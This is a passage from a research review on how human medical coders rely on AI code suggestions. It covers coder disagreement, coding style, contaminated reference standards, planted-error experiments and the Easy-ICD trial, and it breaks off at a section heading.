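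Complicated records produce more disagreement. In *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients* (2008), three coders coded the same records. Of the codes they chose, only 18% were chosen by all three, and 52% by just one. In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025), two rheumatologists coded diagnoses from English hospital letters in SNOMED CT, a detailed clinical terminology. Their codes matched exactly for 82% of lines with a single diagnosis but only 8% of lines with several.

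The codes that set an American doctor's fee for a visit are no more settled. The coder rates the problems the doctor dealt with, the data the doctor reviewed, and the risk of the treatment, and at least two of the three ratings must reach a code's level to justify using it. Judging that a chronic illness is getting worse rather than stable can raise the first rating from low to moderate.

Nassar, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models*, describe ProFees, an Oracle tool for these codes. To develop it, they had an in-house expert recode 117 real visits. The expert disagreed with the hospital's professional coder on 65 of them (56%), and on 45 of another 99 visits. The professional coder was confirming or correcting a code the doctor had already chosen, which may explain some of the disagreement. With only one expert on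 each side, the figures don't show who was right more often.

Coders disagreed with one another long before language models existed. In a 2002 survey reported by PsychiatryOnline, certified coders agreed on the visit code for hypothetical cases only slightly more than half the time. In the same year, a Michigan hospital group compared coding agencies on emergency visits. According to *Journal Reviews*, the agencies agreed poorly and assigned codes in significantly different proportions. Random errors would tend to leave those proportions similar, so the agencies probably had different coding habits.

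### Coding style

Shing and colleagues call such habits coding style, meaning a coder's or hospital's policy on what to code and how much documentation to require. They write the probability of a code as *p*(code | note, *ψ*), where *ψ* is the style. The official guidelines limit which codes a coder may use for a note, and her style determines which of those she picks.

Two teams with different coding styles assigned entirely different codes to the same ACI-Bench visit, yet a professional auditor judged all four codes defensible. One team entered K59.09 (other constipation) and Z28.310 (not vaccinated against COVID-19). The other entered K59.00 (constipation, unspecified) and G82.50 (quadriplegia, unspecified). Both teams recorded the constipation, with different precision, but one added an administrative fact and the other a coexisting condition.

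Suppose a tool suggests the first pair to a coder:

| What the coder does | Scored against the first pair | Scored against the second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both suggestions | No errors | Two wrong codes accepted, two codes missed |
| Rejects both and enters the second pair | Two correct suggestions rejected | No errors |

However, the auditors judged only the codes each team had entered, not the ones it had left out. Entering quadriplegia is defensible here, but omitting it may not have been. Some of the remaining 23% disagreement could therefore be oversight, although Shing and colleagues attribute all of it to style.

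To measure style, they wrote a rubric with ten dimensions, six for diagnosis codes and four for CPT codes. Each runs from 1 to 5:

| Dimension | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems coded | Chief complaint only | Every documented problem |
| Inference | Only conditions the note names | Conditions inferred from tests, drugs or context |
| Administrative codes | None | All that apply |
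| Specificity | Always unspecified | The most specific code that can be inferred |
| Active management | Only if treatment changed | Any documented condition |
| Coexisting conditions | Only those in focus | All mentioned |
| Evidence for a procedure | Full administrative details | Inferred from context |
| Visit level | Lowest defensible | Highest supportable |
| CPT modifiers | Only when required | Applied liberally |
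| Diagnoses linked to a procedure | The single most relevant | All remotely related |

A language model scored a sample of coded notes from each source, and the researchers averaged the scores into a profile. They then turned the profile into written instructions and put them in the prompt of the model that did the coding, Claude Opus 4.8. They tested it on five sets of records, using the codes that came with each set as the reference standard. The table gives F1 scores for diagnosis codes, out of 100:

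| Records | No style given | Matching style | All scores at 1 | All scores at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarised outpatient conversations | 44.5 | 59.1 | 35.2 | 31.0 |
| Outpatient notes from several hospitals | 28.8 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 14.4 |
| ACI-Bench, first team's codes | 47.7 | 69.6 | 50.7 | 27.5 |
| ACI-Bench, second team's codes | 45.8 | 65.9 | 54.4 | 25.3 |
| Inpatient summaries (MIMIC-IV) | 48.8 | 46.1 | 10.7 | 38.4 |

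A matching style raised F1 by 15 to 26 points on the outpatient records, and setting every score to 5 lowered it by 14 to 21 points. Across all five sets, four ways of prompting the model scored between 39 and 49 without a style and between 52 and 56 with a matching one. For CPT codes, a matching style raised the score by 5 points on one set and lowered it slightly on the other.

These results show that a model's score depends heavily on which coders' habits the reference standard reflects, but they are weaker evidence that the rubric captures those habits. The largest gain was on the notes from several hospitals, where setting every score to 1 did nearly as well as the matching style, so most of that gain came from telling the model to enter fewer codes. On the other three outpatient sets, a carefully written prompt with no style instructions scored between 57 and 61, and a matching style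 added only about 3 to 5 points. The two ACI-Bench teams also had almost identical average profiles, so the rubric cannot explain most of the disagreement that prompted the study.

Matching the style did not help on the inpatient records. Shing and colleagues suspect that the rubric doesn't fit them. They designed it on outpatient visits, which averaged 2.3 codes, but the inpatient stays averaged 14.5 and already scored near the top of several scales. Missing evidence is another possible cause. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) points out that MIMIC-IV contains only discharge summaries, although coders based some of the codes on other notes. Style instructions wouldn't help a model find a condition recorded only in a note it doesn't have. Under either explanation, the claim that matching a hospital's style improves inpatient coding remains unproven.

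Not every coding style is legitimate. An outpatient department that codes "probable" diagnoses as certain is breaking the CDC rules. Shing and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences approach the limits of compliance, and say their framework measures preferences without endorsing them. Some styles may exist because they bring in more money. Shing and colleagues cite research finding that patients in private Medicare plans, which receive more money for sicker members, have risk scores 6–16% higher than they would have in traditional Medicare.

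### What disagreement does to measures of reliance

If a coder rejects a defensible suggestion and enters an equally defensible code, a study with a single set of right answers may count this as under-reliance. If she accepts a defensible suggestion that the reference coder would not have chosen, the study may count it as over-reliance.

The effect on the error rates can be large. Coder A, from the previous section, accepted 24 of the 80 suggestions marked wrong in the reference standard, or 30%. Suppose 20 of those 80 were defensible and she accepted 12 of the 20. She then accepted only 12 of the 60 suggestions that were really wrong, or 20%. Suppose also that in 8 of the 20 cases where she rejected a suggestion marked correct, she entered a defensible alternative. Her under-reliance rate then falls from 5% to 3%.

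A comparison group without the tool does not fully solve this problem. Coders who see the suggestions may drift towards the tool's coding style. The assisted group will then look more accurate if the reference coders share that style and less accurate if they don't, even if the tool caused no real errors.

Coding style also complicates moving a tool between sites. Suppose a hospital that codes only the problems treated that day installs a tool trained elsewhere to code every documented problem. Its coders would reject many of the suggestions and soon distrust the tool. A manager comparing their decisions with codes from the site where the tool was trained would see severe under-reliance. But the coders would be right under their hospital's policy, and training them to trust the tool more would make their coding worse.

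Shing and colleagues tested extreme styles but did not test one hospital's style at another, so a typical move between hospitals might hurt performance less. They also tested PLM-ICD, an older model trained on the MIMIC-IV inpatient records. It scored 50.1 on those records but between 11.4 and 29.6 on the four outpatient sets. Part of that drop must come from the difference between inpatient and outpatient notes.

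The in-house expert who helped refine the prompts for ProFees also coded the 99 visits used to test it. ProFees beat a commercial system by more than 30 percentage points on those visits, but some of that lead may come from prompts that match the expert's coding habits. Those habits probably don't explain all of its performance, because ProFees kept its large lead over a simple prompt on the 54 visits where the expert and the hospital's coder agreed.

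### When the reference coders have seen the suggestions

A reference standard is contaminated if the people who produced it had seen the tool's suggestions. Some of the tool's mistakes then count as correct, so the standard agrees with the tool partly because the tool influenced it.

Suppose a hospital uses coder A's finished records as the reference standard. They contain 444 codes, including 24 wrong suggestions she accepted, but not the 60 true codes that both she and the tool missed. Against these records, the tool's F1 score rises from 0.816 to 0.874. Coder B's records would give the tool the same score, although she accepted 70 wrong suggestions. A third coder who correctly rejected one of those wrong codes would seem to under-rely on the tool, and nobody would notice if she missed the same 60 codes.

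In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how AI suggestions change the labels used as a reference standard. Online workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt, and the researchers kept every label that at least three of them chose. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from workers who had no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from workers who saw its suggestions. One rare label became nearly five times as common when workers saw suggestions. The way the suggestions were presented also mattered. When the researchers kept only labels that all five workers chose, those labels included 8% of GPT-4's suggestions if workers hadn't seen them and 38% if the screen highlighted them in advance, much as a coding tool pre-fills codes.

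The task was deliberately subjective and the workers were not experts, so professional coders might be harder to sway. But when two codes are equally defensible, even a careful coder may choose the one the tool suggests, which contaminates the reference standard with the tool's style.

A shared tool makes coders' choices more alike, so agreement between coders does not show whether their codes are correct. In *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders*, Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas (2018) trained six medical students to use a tool that suggested codes from earlier coders' work. Agreement on clinical trial eligibility criteria rose from 0.19 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers did not check whether the codes were correct.

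Contamination is most likely when a study takes its reference codes from routine records at a hospital that already uses a tool. Shing and colleagues describe the codes for their notes from several hospitals as "possibly AI-assisted". The same risk would arise in Dai and colleagues' Taiwanese trial if the reference codes came from staff who had worked with the tool.

### Ways to build a better reference standard

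The cheapest reference standard is one coder's work, as in the Scandinavian trial by Chomutare and colleagues, but it contains that coder's mistakes and reflects their coding style. The usual improvement is to have two people code each record independently and a third settle their differences. This catches many mistakes and shows how often the first two coders disagreed, which a study should report.

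Having two people code each record and a third resolve their disagreements is slow and expensive. At the 22 minutes per inpatient record that Dai and colleagues report, two people coding 500 records would need about 367 hours before the third person began. Coding the short Russian diagnoses in *RuCCoD* (2025) took an estimated 85 hours and cost $1,020 for each annotator.

The third coder also has a style, which she applies to every disputed record. Training coders until they agree may have a similar effect. In *Field testing a new ICD coding system*, a trial of ICD-11, two coders had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.50 on the main condition after 40 charts. Kappa rose above 0.8 after further training, discussion and expert guidance. Such training can correct misunderstandings of the rules, but it can also teach coders the same arbitrary preference.

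The benefit of using two coders and arbitration may also be modest. In the Amazon audit, 10% of the codes that Yuan and colleagues produced this way were indefensible, compared with 14% of the single expert's. Yuan and colleagues had earlier called the single expert's set less consistent and reported that outside experts rated the two-coder set more highly. Shing was a lead author of both studies, and the later Amazon audit treats most of the difference between the two sets as a matter of style.

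An audit for defensibility deals with differences in coding style more directly, because the auditor checks only whether the record supports each code. It also takes less work than coding every record from scratch. But an auditor who sees a plausible code may approve it without looking for a better one, and she cannot detect missing codes unless she also reads the record for them.

Whether a code is acceptable also depends on how it will be used. Del-Pinto and colleagues note that a code precise enough for a broad study of arthritis may be too vague for finding patients with one subtype. They had a panel of clinicians agree on reference codes and then grade the codes from two doctors and a commercial tool. The tool's answers matched the reference exactly in 62% of cases, but the panel rated 88% as good or acceptable. The panel included the two doctors and could see their codes while setting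 the reference, which probably favoured the doctors over the tool.

A study can instead accept several right answers. *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* describes a coding exam in China that did this for some cases, for instance when the order of the codes didn't matter. For assisted coding, researchers could sort codes into required, optional and unsupported. Accepting or rejecting an optional code would then not count against the coder.

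Some codes are alternatives. K59.09 and K59.00 may each be acceptable for the constipation patient, but she needs only one, so the answer key has to list acceptable combinations. Several experts must work on each record to find them, and they will still miss some. A key that accepts several answers can also hide differences that matter, since two defensible codes may bring different payments. A hospital testing a tool for its own use could avoid many of these problems by writing down its coding policy first and having the reference coders follow it, but the results would then apply only to hospitals with similar policies.

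Blinding the reference coders to the tool directly addresses contamination. It adds little cost if the study was already going to pay for fresh coding, but it rules out using routine codes that staff assigned with the tool's help. Blinding can also be incomplete. In *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, the physicians reviewing charts could not see the codes in the administrative data, but they could still see codes in the medical records. The ACI-Bench files from Yuan and colleagues include candidate codes from other software, which would have contaminated the reference if the coders saw them before choosing their own.

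Even perfect blinding leaves a bias against the tool. Unaided coders overlook conditions, and if the tool finds one that they all missed, its correct suggestion counts as wrong and the coder who accepts it appears to over-rely. To correct this, researchers can collect every code proposed by the blinded coders, the tool and the study's participants, hide the source of each, and have a separate panel judge them against the record. The panel would have to judge many more codes and would still miss any condition that nobody had proposed.

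## Laboratory experiments with planted errors

A planted error is a suggestion that researchers deliberately make wrong or leave out to see whether people notice. Planting errors lets researchers avoid much of the argument over which suggestions are right. Because they also decide who sees which errors, they can work out how the suggestions affected people's answers.

The closest direct test of coding suggestions comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) recruited 18 people with clinical training from nine American institutions. Four had graduated from medical school and 14 were in their third or fourth year. Each spent about eight hours labelling anonymous hospital notes for $20 an hour.

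This task was similar to clinical coding but not the same. Participants marked every passage that named a clinical concept, such as a symptom, drug or procedure, and labelled it from a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. In the pneumonia summary from the first section, they would have labelled the old kidney stone and the amlodipine, which a hospital coder would not code. They also didn't have to choose a principal diagnosis or follow payment rules. But like coders, they had to find what needed a label and then search a large vocabulary for the right one.

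The tools are also outdated. One program ranked labels using older text-retrieval methods, and another filled in a label wherever the words of the note exactly matched a term in the vocabulary. Language models now do better, so these programs' error rates are a poor guide to those of current products. The findings on how people responded to errors are more likely to still apply.

### A list with the right answer missing

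In stage one, participants highlighted a passage and then chose its label. Five people had only a search box. Six also saw a list of ten suggested labels for each passage. Seven saw the same list, but the researchers had removed the correct label for a quarter of the less obvious terms. Everyone first practised with their own version to learn its strengths and weaknesses.

Levy and colleagues recorded how often people went on to search for a label themselves, a measure of reliance that did not depend on a questionnaire.

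| | No list | Normal list | List with answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Correct label on the list | – | 83% | 73% |
| Searched when the answer was listed | – | 17% | 17% |
| Searched on terms the program usually fails on | – | 85% | 82% |
| Recall on those terms (median) | 52% | 49% | 48% |
| Searched on terms chosen for removal | – | 15% (answer still listed) | 73% |
| Recall on terms chosen for removal (average) | 76% | 76% | 53% |

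People were good at noticing the terms the program usually fails on. They searched more than 80% of the time on those terms, and did almost as well as people who had no list.

Removing labels did much more harm. The program normally handled these terms well, and people searched on only 73% of them. Recall for these terms was 23 percentage points lower than in the other two groups. Some people chose a close but incorrect label, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram, and others reported that the vocabulary had no suitable label.

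In both situations, the list contained no right answer, so people who judged it only by its contents should have searched about equally often. They searched less where they expected the program to succeed, which suggests that they were relying on a mental model of the tool, a working idea of what it does well and badly. This model saved them time when it was accurate and misled them when the tool failed unexpectedly.

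Another explanation is possible because the two situations involved different terms, and the lists with answers removed may have contained more tempting near misses. The difference between 82% and 73% is also modest and comes from seven people. The fall in recall is stronger evidence because it compares the same terms across randomly assigned groups. The searches people did not make are roughly enough to explain the fall. If everyone who did not search chose wrongly, and those who searched did as well as the other groups, recall would be about 55% (0.73 × 0.76).

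This suggests that in clinical coding, a tool's unexpected failures are more dangerous than its familiar ones. A coder who has always found the right code for a common condition among the tool's suggestions has little reason to search elsewhere when the yearly update replaces that code.

The list was otherwise useful. People with a list took a median of 3 seconds to label a passage, compared with 6 seconds for people without one, and the normal list led people to label 12% more passages.

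### Labels already in place

Stage two tested pre-filled labels. Levy and colleagues reassigned the same people to four groups, all of which kept the normal list from stage one:

- Three people had only the list.
- Four also had labels already in place for 76% of the concepts. About 15% of these labels were wrong.
- Five had the same labels with a flag showing whether the program's confidence was high or low.
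- Five had the same labels plus extra errors, which marked passages that needed no label at all. The researchers took these from the real output of two other programs.

These groups add up to 17, and the paper does not account for the eighteenth person. It also gives the number of extra errors as 21 in one place and 32 in another.

One click was enough to accept a pre-filled label. The figures below are medians, except for the 99% and the 33%.

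| | Pre-filled labels and list | List only |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on concepts the tool labelled correctly | over 99% | 86% |
| Wrong labels accepted unchanged | 17% | – |
| Unnecessary labels kept | 33% | – |
| Missed concepts that people marked themselves | 58% | 74% |

People accepted nearly every correct label, so there was almost no under-reliance, and they corrected most of the wrong ones. Omission was a larger problem. People with pre-filled labels overlooked 42% of the concepts that the tool had missed, compared with 26% for people with only the list, so the tool's net effect was an increase of 16 percentage points.

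The loss was greatest for multi-word terms. People marked 31% of these terms when other labels were already in place and 64% when there were none. Everyone in the list-only group marked "decompensated CHF", or worsening heart failure, but only half of the others did. The program had probably already labelled "CHF", so the passage looked finished. A coder might make the same mistake by leaving a general code in place when the record supports a more specific one.

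The comparison group had only three people, but comparing each person's results with their own earlier work supports the same conclusion. On the kinds of concept that the program does not pre-fill, recall fell by an average of 12% from stage one among people with pre-filled labels, and rose by 4% among those without. Everyone had a list in stage two, so the list cannot explain the difference. This is the best evidence here that pre-filling a label affects people differently from suggesting one, although it comes from one small experiment.

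The participants did not notice the change. In the exit survey, everyone who had pre-filled labels said the labels made it easier to mark the remaining concepts. One person reported double-checking for unmarked passages, but their recall on those passages had fallen from 63% to 37%. An evaluator relying on user surveys would have concluded that pre-filling made people more thorough.

People also differed greatly in how many wrong labels they accepted. Most accepted 10–20%, but one accepted 8% and another 58%. The person who accepted 58% had scored above average in stage one, so weak skills do not explain the high rate. Those who accepted more wrong labels also tended to keep more unnecessary ones (a correlation of 0.70), which suggests that some people are generally more willing to accept what is on the screen.

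Some of the accepted errors were easy to catch. Ten people accepted "persistence" as the label for a persistent cough, although the vocabulary defines it as mental perseverance. The screen showed the label's category, and a button beside it opened the definition.

Even so, pre-filling slightly increased the share of all concepts that people labelled correctly, because the tool supplied many they would otherwise have missed. It saved less time than people thought. Choosing a label took a median of 5 seconds when the pre-filled one was right and 7 seconds without pre-filling, but people spent about 5 seconds longer than usual when it was wrong. A hospital that mainly wants common conditions recorded consistently might accept this trade-off, but it would be a poor one for a hospital that expects its coders to catch what the software misses.

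### Which errors people miss

The annotation experiment mentioned in the first section tested pre-filled answers on a much larger scale, but its evidence is indirect because the task was not medical. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. Each person checked ten figures. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

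The workers caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the reporting rules, even though the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. Many clinical coding errors also break a rule. The code for a current kidney stone looks right to a coder who only checks that the summary mentions a kidney stone, and the coder has to apply the rule about earlier episodes to see that it is wrong.

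Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, and this extra effort discouraged corrections. But these workers also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. In signal detection terms, the extra work changed their bias more than their ability to tell right figures from wrong ones. This shift still matters to a hospital if accepting a wrong code does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

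A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no real difference, and neither did making the first three figures all right or all wrong. Three examples may be too few to form the kind of mental model that the MIT participants seem to have built over several hours.

Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Both falls are far larger than the 17% of wrong labels that people accepted in the MIT study. Rating a mammogram takes more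 judgement than comparing a label with a few words of text, which may explain part of the difference.

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* studied a task closer to coding, in which experts decide how secret a document is by comparing it with a written guide. Wrong suggestions led the experts to make more errors. The experts were also more confident when they followed a wrong suggestion than when they correctly ignored one. If coders behave the same way, asking them to flag the codes they are unsure about would miss many of the errors that the tool caused.

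*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a wider review of medical decision support, found that wrong AI advice reduced clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. Only five studies in the review measured performance, decisions and attitudes together, so it is often unclear why performance fell.

### Showing the tool's confidence

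In the MIT experiment, people who saw confidence flags corrected no more of the wrong labels than people who did not. The flags could have helped them decide which labels to check, since high-confidence labels were right 90% of the time and low-confidence ones 70%. One participant said that they did "not pay too much attention to the symbols."

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had more success with percentages. They asked 108 people with no medical expertise in diabetes to choose the better of two meals for someone with type 2 diabetes, 20 times over. For each pair, participants chose alone, chose again after seeing the AI's answer, and chose a third time after seeing one of six displays:

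- a written explanation
- a picture with the foods labelled
- confidence figures for the AI and for the participant
- a request to rate their own confidence and the AI's
- questions to think about
- a chart of how well they and the AI had done so far

Participants who saw only the AI's answer made both kinds of error. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched in 200 of 481 cases (a relative AI reliance of 0.42) and ignored the good advice in the other 58%. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 109 of 203 cases (a relative self-reliance of 0.54) and gave up a correct answer in the other 46%. Chen and colleagues emphasise over-reliance, but under-reliance was at least as common in their data.

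Confidence figures then improved accuracy, and people became better at following the AI when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. The results for the other displays are harder to use because the paper's text and tables sometimes swap their names. For example, in the text the questions lowered people's trust, but in the table the same numbers appear under the performance chart.

Even the result for confidence figures is uncertain. Only 18 people saw each display, and no group answered a third time without a display, so some of the improvement may have come from having another look. The researchers also used a language model to estimate the participant's own confidence, and their prompt gave the model the correct answer, so the figure on the screen may have hinted at that answer.

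Attention may explain why the two experiments had different results. The meal study showed the percentages as a separate step, just before a choice between two options. The MIT flags were small symbols in a task with hundreds of labels. A coding screen is more like the MIT task, so a hospital shouldn't assume that coders will use a confidence score just because the screen shows one. A score beside each suggestion also doesn't help coders find codes that the tool missed.

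### Explanations and highlighted evidence

Many coding tools show the part of the record that supports each suggested code. This should make wrong codes easier to catch, but studies of explanations in other tasks have had mixed results. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

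Highlighting often makes a suggestion much quicker to check, because the coder can read one marked sentence instead of a long record. But this helps the coder catch a mistake only if the marked text reveals it. If the tool wrongly suggested a code for a current kidney stone and highlighted "Kidney stone in 2011", a careful coder would notice the date. If it highlighted only "Kidney stone", the wrong code would look better supported.

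The form of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers kept the model's real mistakes and did not plant any.

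| | Single diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's (first) diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Their evidence for this is weak, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. When they analysed only the cases in which all three forms were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference.

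Ranked lists are common in coding, so the result for them is a warning. Radiologists who had a list followed the wrong first answer more than twice as often, even though a list may seem to invite comparison. However, the model was wrong on only seven cases when it gave a list, five when it gave a single diagnosis and four when it gave reasoning, and these were not all the same cases. The MIT participants also coped well with most bad lists. A direct test with codes would have to show the same wrong suggestion in each form.

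Research on explanations for ICD coding has mostly measured the explanations without testing them on users. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) used hospital records in which professional coders had marked the words that justified each code, and checked whether models highlighted the same words. On 61 discharge summaries, the best model picked out at least one of the right words in about 80% of cases. Two of the researchers judged that in 46% of the apparent misses, the highlighted words still had the right meaning, for instance because the same condition appeared elsewhere in the record.

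Nobody used these highlights to accept or reject a code, so the 80% does not directly measure reliance. The calculation also leaves out the codes that the model suggested wrongly, because coders had marked evidence only for codes they considered correct. The highlights for wrong codes matter most for over-reliance, because they affect how convincing a wrong suggestion looks. Beckh and colleagues recommend that researchers at least report how many wrong codes the model suggested, and warn that explanations can lead to over-trust or algorithm aversion.

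*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) adds a test of faithfulness, which is how well a highlight reflects the model's basis for a code. If the highlight is faithful, the model should perform about as well when it is given only the highlighted words, and much worse when those words are removed. This test is useful for developers, but a faithful highlight can still lead a coder to accept a wrong code. The paper also estimates plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, by comparing the highlights with words that people had marked, again without observing any coding decisions.

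*MKE-Coder* (2025) measured the work of only four coders, two novices and two with two to five years' experience. They coded the same 100 Chinese records three times, with three weeks between rounds, using a tool that showed codes with supporting evidence, a tool based on a different model, and no tool. With the evidence tool, the novices were 8.65% more accurate than when working alone, and the experienced pair were 3.35% more accurate. All four also worked faster.

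Evidence may not have caused these gains, because the two tools also differed in the accuracy of their codes. The paper does not report how many wrong suggestions the coders accepted or how many missed codes they added. The coders said the evidence made them trust the tool more and tolerate more of its mistakes, which could lead to better or worse decisions. The paper also treats full supporting evidence as a reason to skip the rest of the record. This would save time, but a coder who did so could not find conditions the tool had missed.

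### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

Another remedy is cognitive forcing, which adds a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion, such as giving their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such steps reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, and that they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the effect of requiring people to decide before they see AI advice. In the experiment, 240 trainee teachers in China chose a teaching plan, and a reason for it, for each of several classroom situations. Yan randomly divided them into three groups. One group answered before seeing AI advice, another saw the advice first, and a third had no advice. Six of the 12 pieces of advice contained a deliberate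 error, written in a professional, plausible style.

Deciding first nearly doubled the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason when the advice was wrong (odds ratio 1.91). It had no statistically significant effect when the advice was right, though the estimate was slightly unfavourable (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13). Yan accepts that this result does not prove the two orders are equally good.

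This possible loss of accuracy matters more when the tool is usually right. Suppose people who see the advice first answer correctly 80% of the time when the advice is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. Yan's odds ratios would change these figures to about 77% and 66%. If half the advice is wrong, as in the experiment, average accuracy rises from 65% to 71%. If only one suggestion in six is wrong, as in the example of coder A, it stays at about 75%. The starting percentages are invented and the odds ratio of 0.82 is uncertain, but the example shows why a remedy that works in an experiment with many errors may achieve little with an accurate tool.

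*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 American physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points. The trial included no planted errors, and the AI alone scored higher than physicians using conventional resources, so its influence usually helped.

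Other forcing steps have failed. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric judgements of violence risk, in which three such steps did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. Users may also resist the steps that do work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome.

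Requiring clinical coders to decide on every record before seeing the AI's suggestions would probably prevent many omissions but lose most of the time savings. Levy and colleagues suggest hiding pre-filled labels during a first round of work and having another person add any that were missed. They also suggest marking passages in advance without choosing a label, which would save some searching but leave the choice to the person. They did not test either idea. A hospital could also require coders to decide first only on a sample of records, or on the kinds of cases its tool handles worst.

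### From the laboratory to the coding office

Laboratory experiments provide the strongest evidence that suggestions cause errors. In stage one of the MIT study, for example, the groups differed only in what the screen showed them, apart from chance differences, and the researchers knew which answers they had removed. Finished hospital records don't allow this kind of comparison.

The size of the effect in the workplace is much less certain, partly because planted errors are common in experiments. They made up half of the advice for the trainee teachers, four of the seven greenhouse gas figures that counted, and 12 of the last 40 mammogram ratings. People who keep meeting errors may stay more alert than a coder whose tool is nearly always right. But a coder may also learn over months where a tool tends to fail, which participants can't do in an hour.

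Experiments also simplify the decision. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 study of how physicians learn from evidence that contradicts an AI, acknowledges that its participants had much less information than doctors normally have and only two options to choose from. Coders have thousands of options. They can also look through the whole record or ask the doctor what a note means, which gives them more ways to discover an error, although a longer record has more places where they can miss a code.

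Levy and colleagues point out that mistakes had no consequences for their participants, who might have taken more care at work. But the participants also had no quota to meet, and a coder who must finish a set number of records each day may check less than a student paid by the hour. The experiment could therefore have overestimated or underestimated over-reliance in practice.

Coders may also look harder at a suggestion that lowers the hospital's bill than at one that raises it. None of these experiments could test for this, because none attached a payment to the codes or labels. The 75 pence bonus in the greenhouse gas study is a poor substitute, since it was small and rewarded only accuracy. Researchers could test some of these pressures in the laboratory by randomly assigning professional coders to different time limits, or by showing some of them what each code would pay.

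## Trials that compare coding with and without suggestions

A hospital considering a coding tool usually wants to know whether its coders will work faster and make fewer mistakes. In comparative trials, coders handle some records with the tool and some without it, and researchers compare their speed and accuracy. None of the trials below included deliberately wrong suggestions, so they can reveal reliance only through the tools' own mistakes.

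### The Easy-ICD trial

Chomutare and colleagues ran the Scandinavian trial of Easy-ICD because earlier tests had disagreed. Some found that tools made coding faster but no more accurate, and others found the opposite. The researchers suspected that note length explained part of the difference.

Fifteen people from Norway and Sweden, 11 of them with more than five years' experience, each coded 20 Swedish discharge summaries from a gastrointestinal department. Everyone coded ten long notes first, averaging 307 words, and then ten short ones, averaging 166. One group had the tool for the short notes and the other had it for the long notes. The tool gave five to seven suggestions per note. The times below are medians.

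| | Group 1 (9 people) | Group 2 (6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Long notes | No tool: 270 seconds, 62% right | Tool: 121.5 seconds, 67% right |
| Short notes | Tool: 119 seconds, 70% right | No tool: 101.5 seconds, 60% right |

Chomutare and colleagues found that people with the tool took 123 seconds (46%) less on the long notes, with a 95% confidence interval of 81 to 164 seconds. On the short notes, people with the tool were slightly slower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

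Accuracy was higher with the tool on both long and short notes, but neither difference was statistically significant. The confidence intervals were wide, ranging from 11 percentage points worse with the tool to 20 points better on the long notes, and from 5 points worse to 26 points better on the short notes.

Even the long notes were short compared with American discharge summaries, which average about 1,600 words in the MIMIC-III database, according to *MKE-Coder*. The tool also covered only the ICD-10 chapter on diseases of the digestive system, and its developers had trained it on 415 codes.

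### Were the two groups alike?

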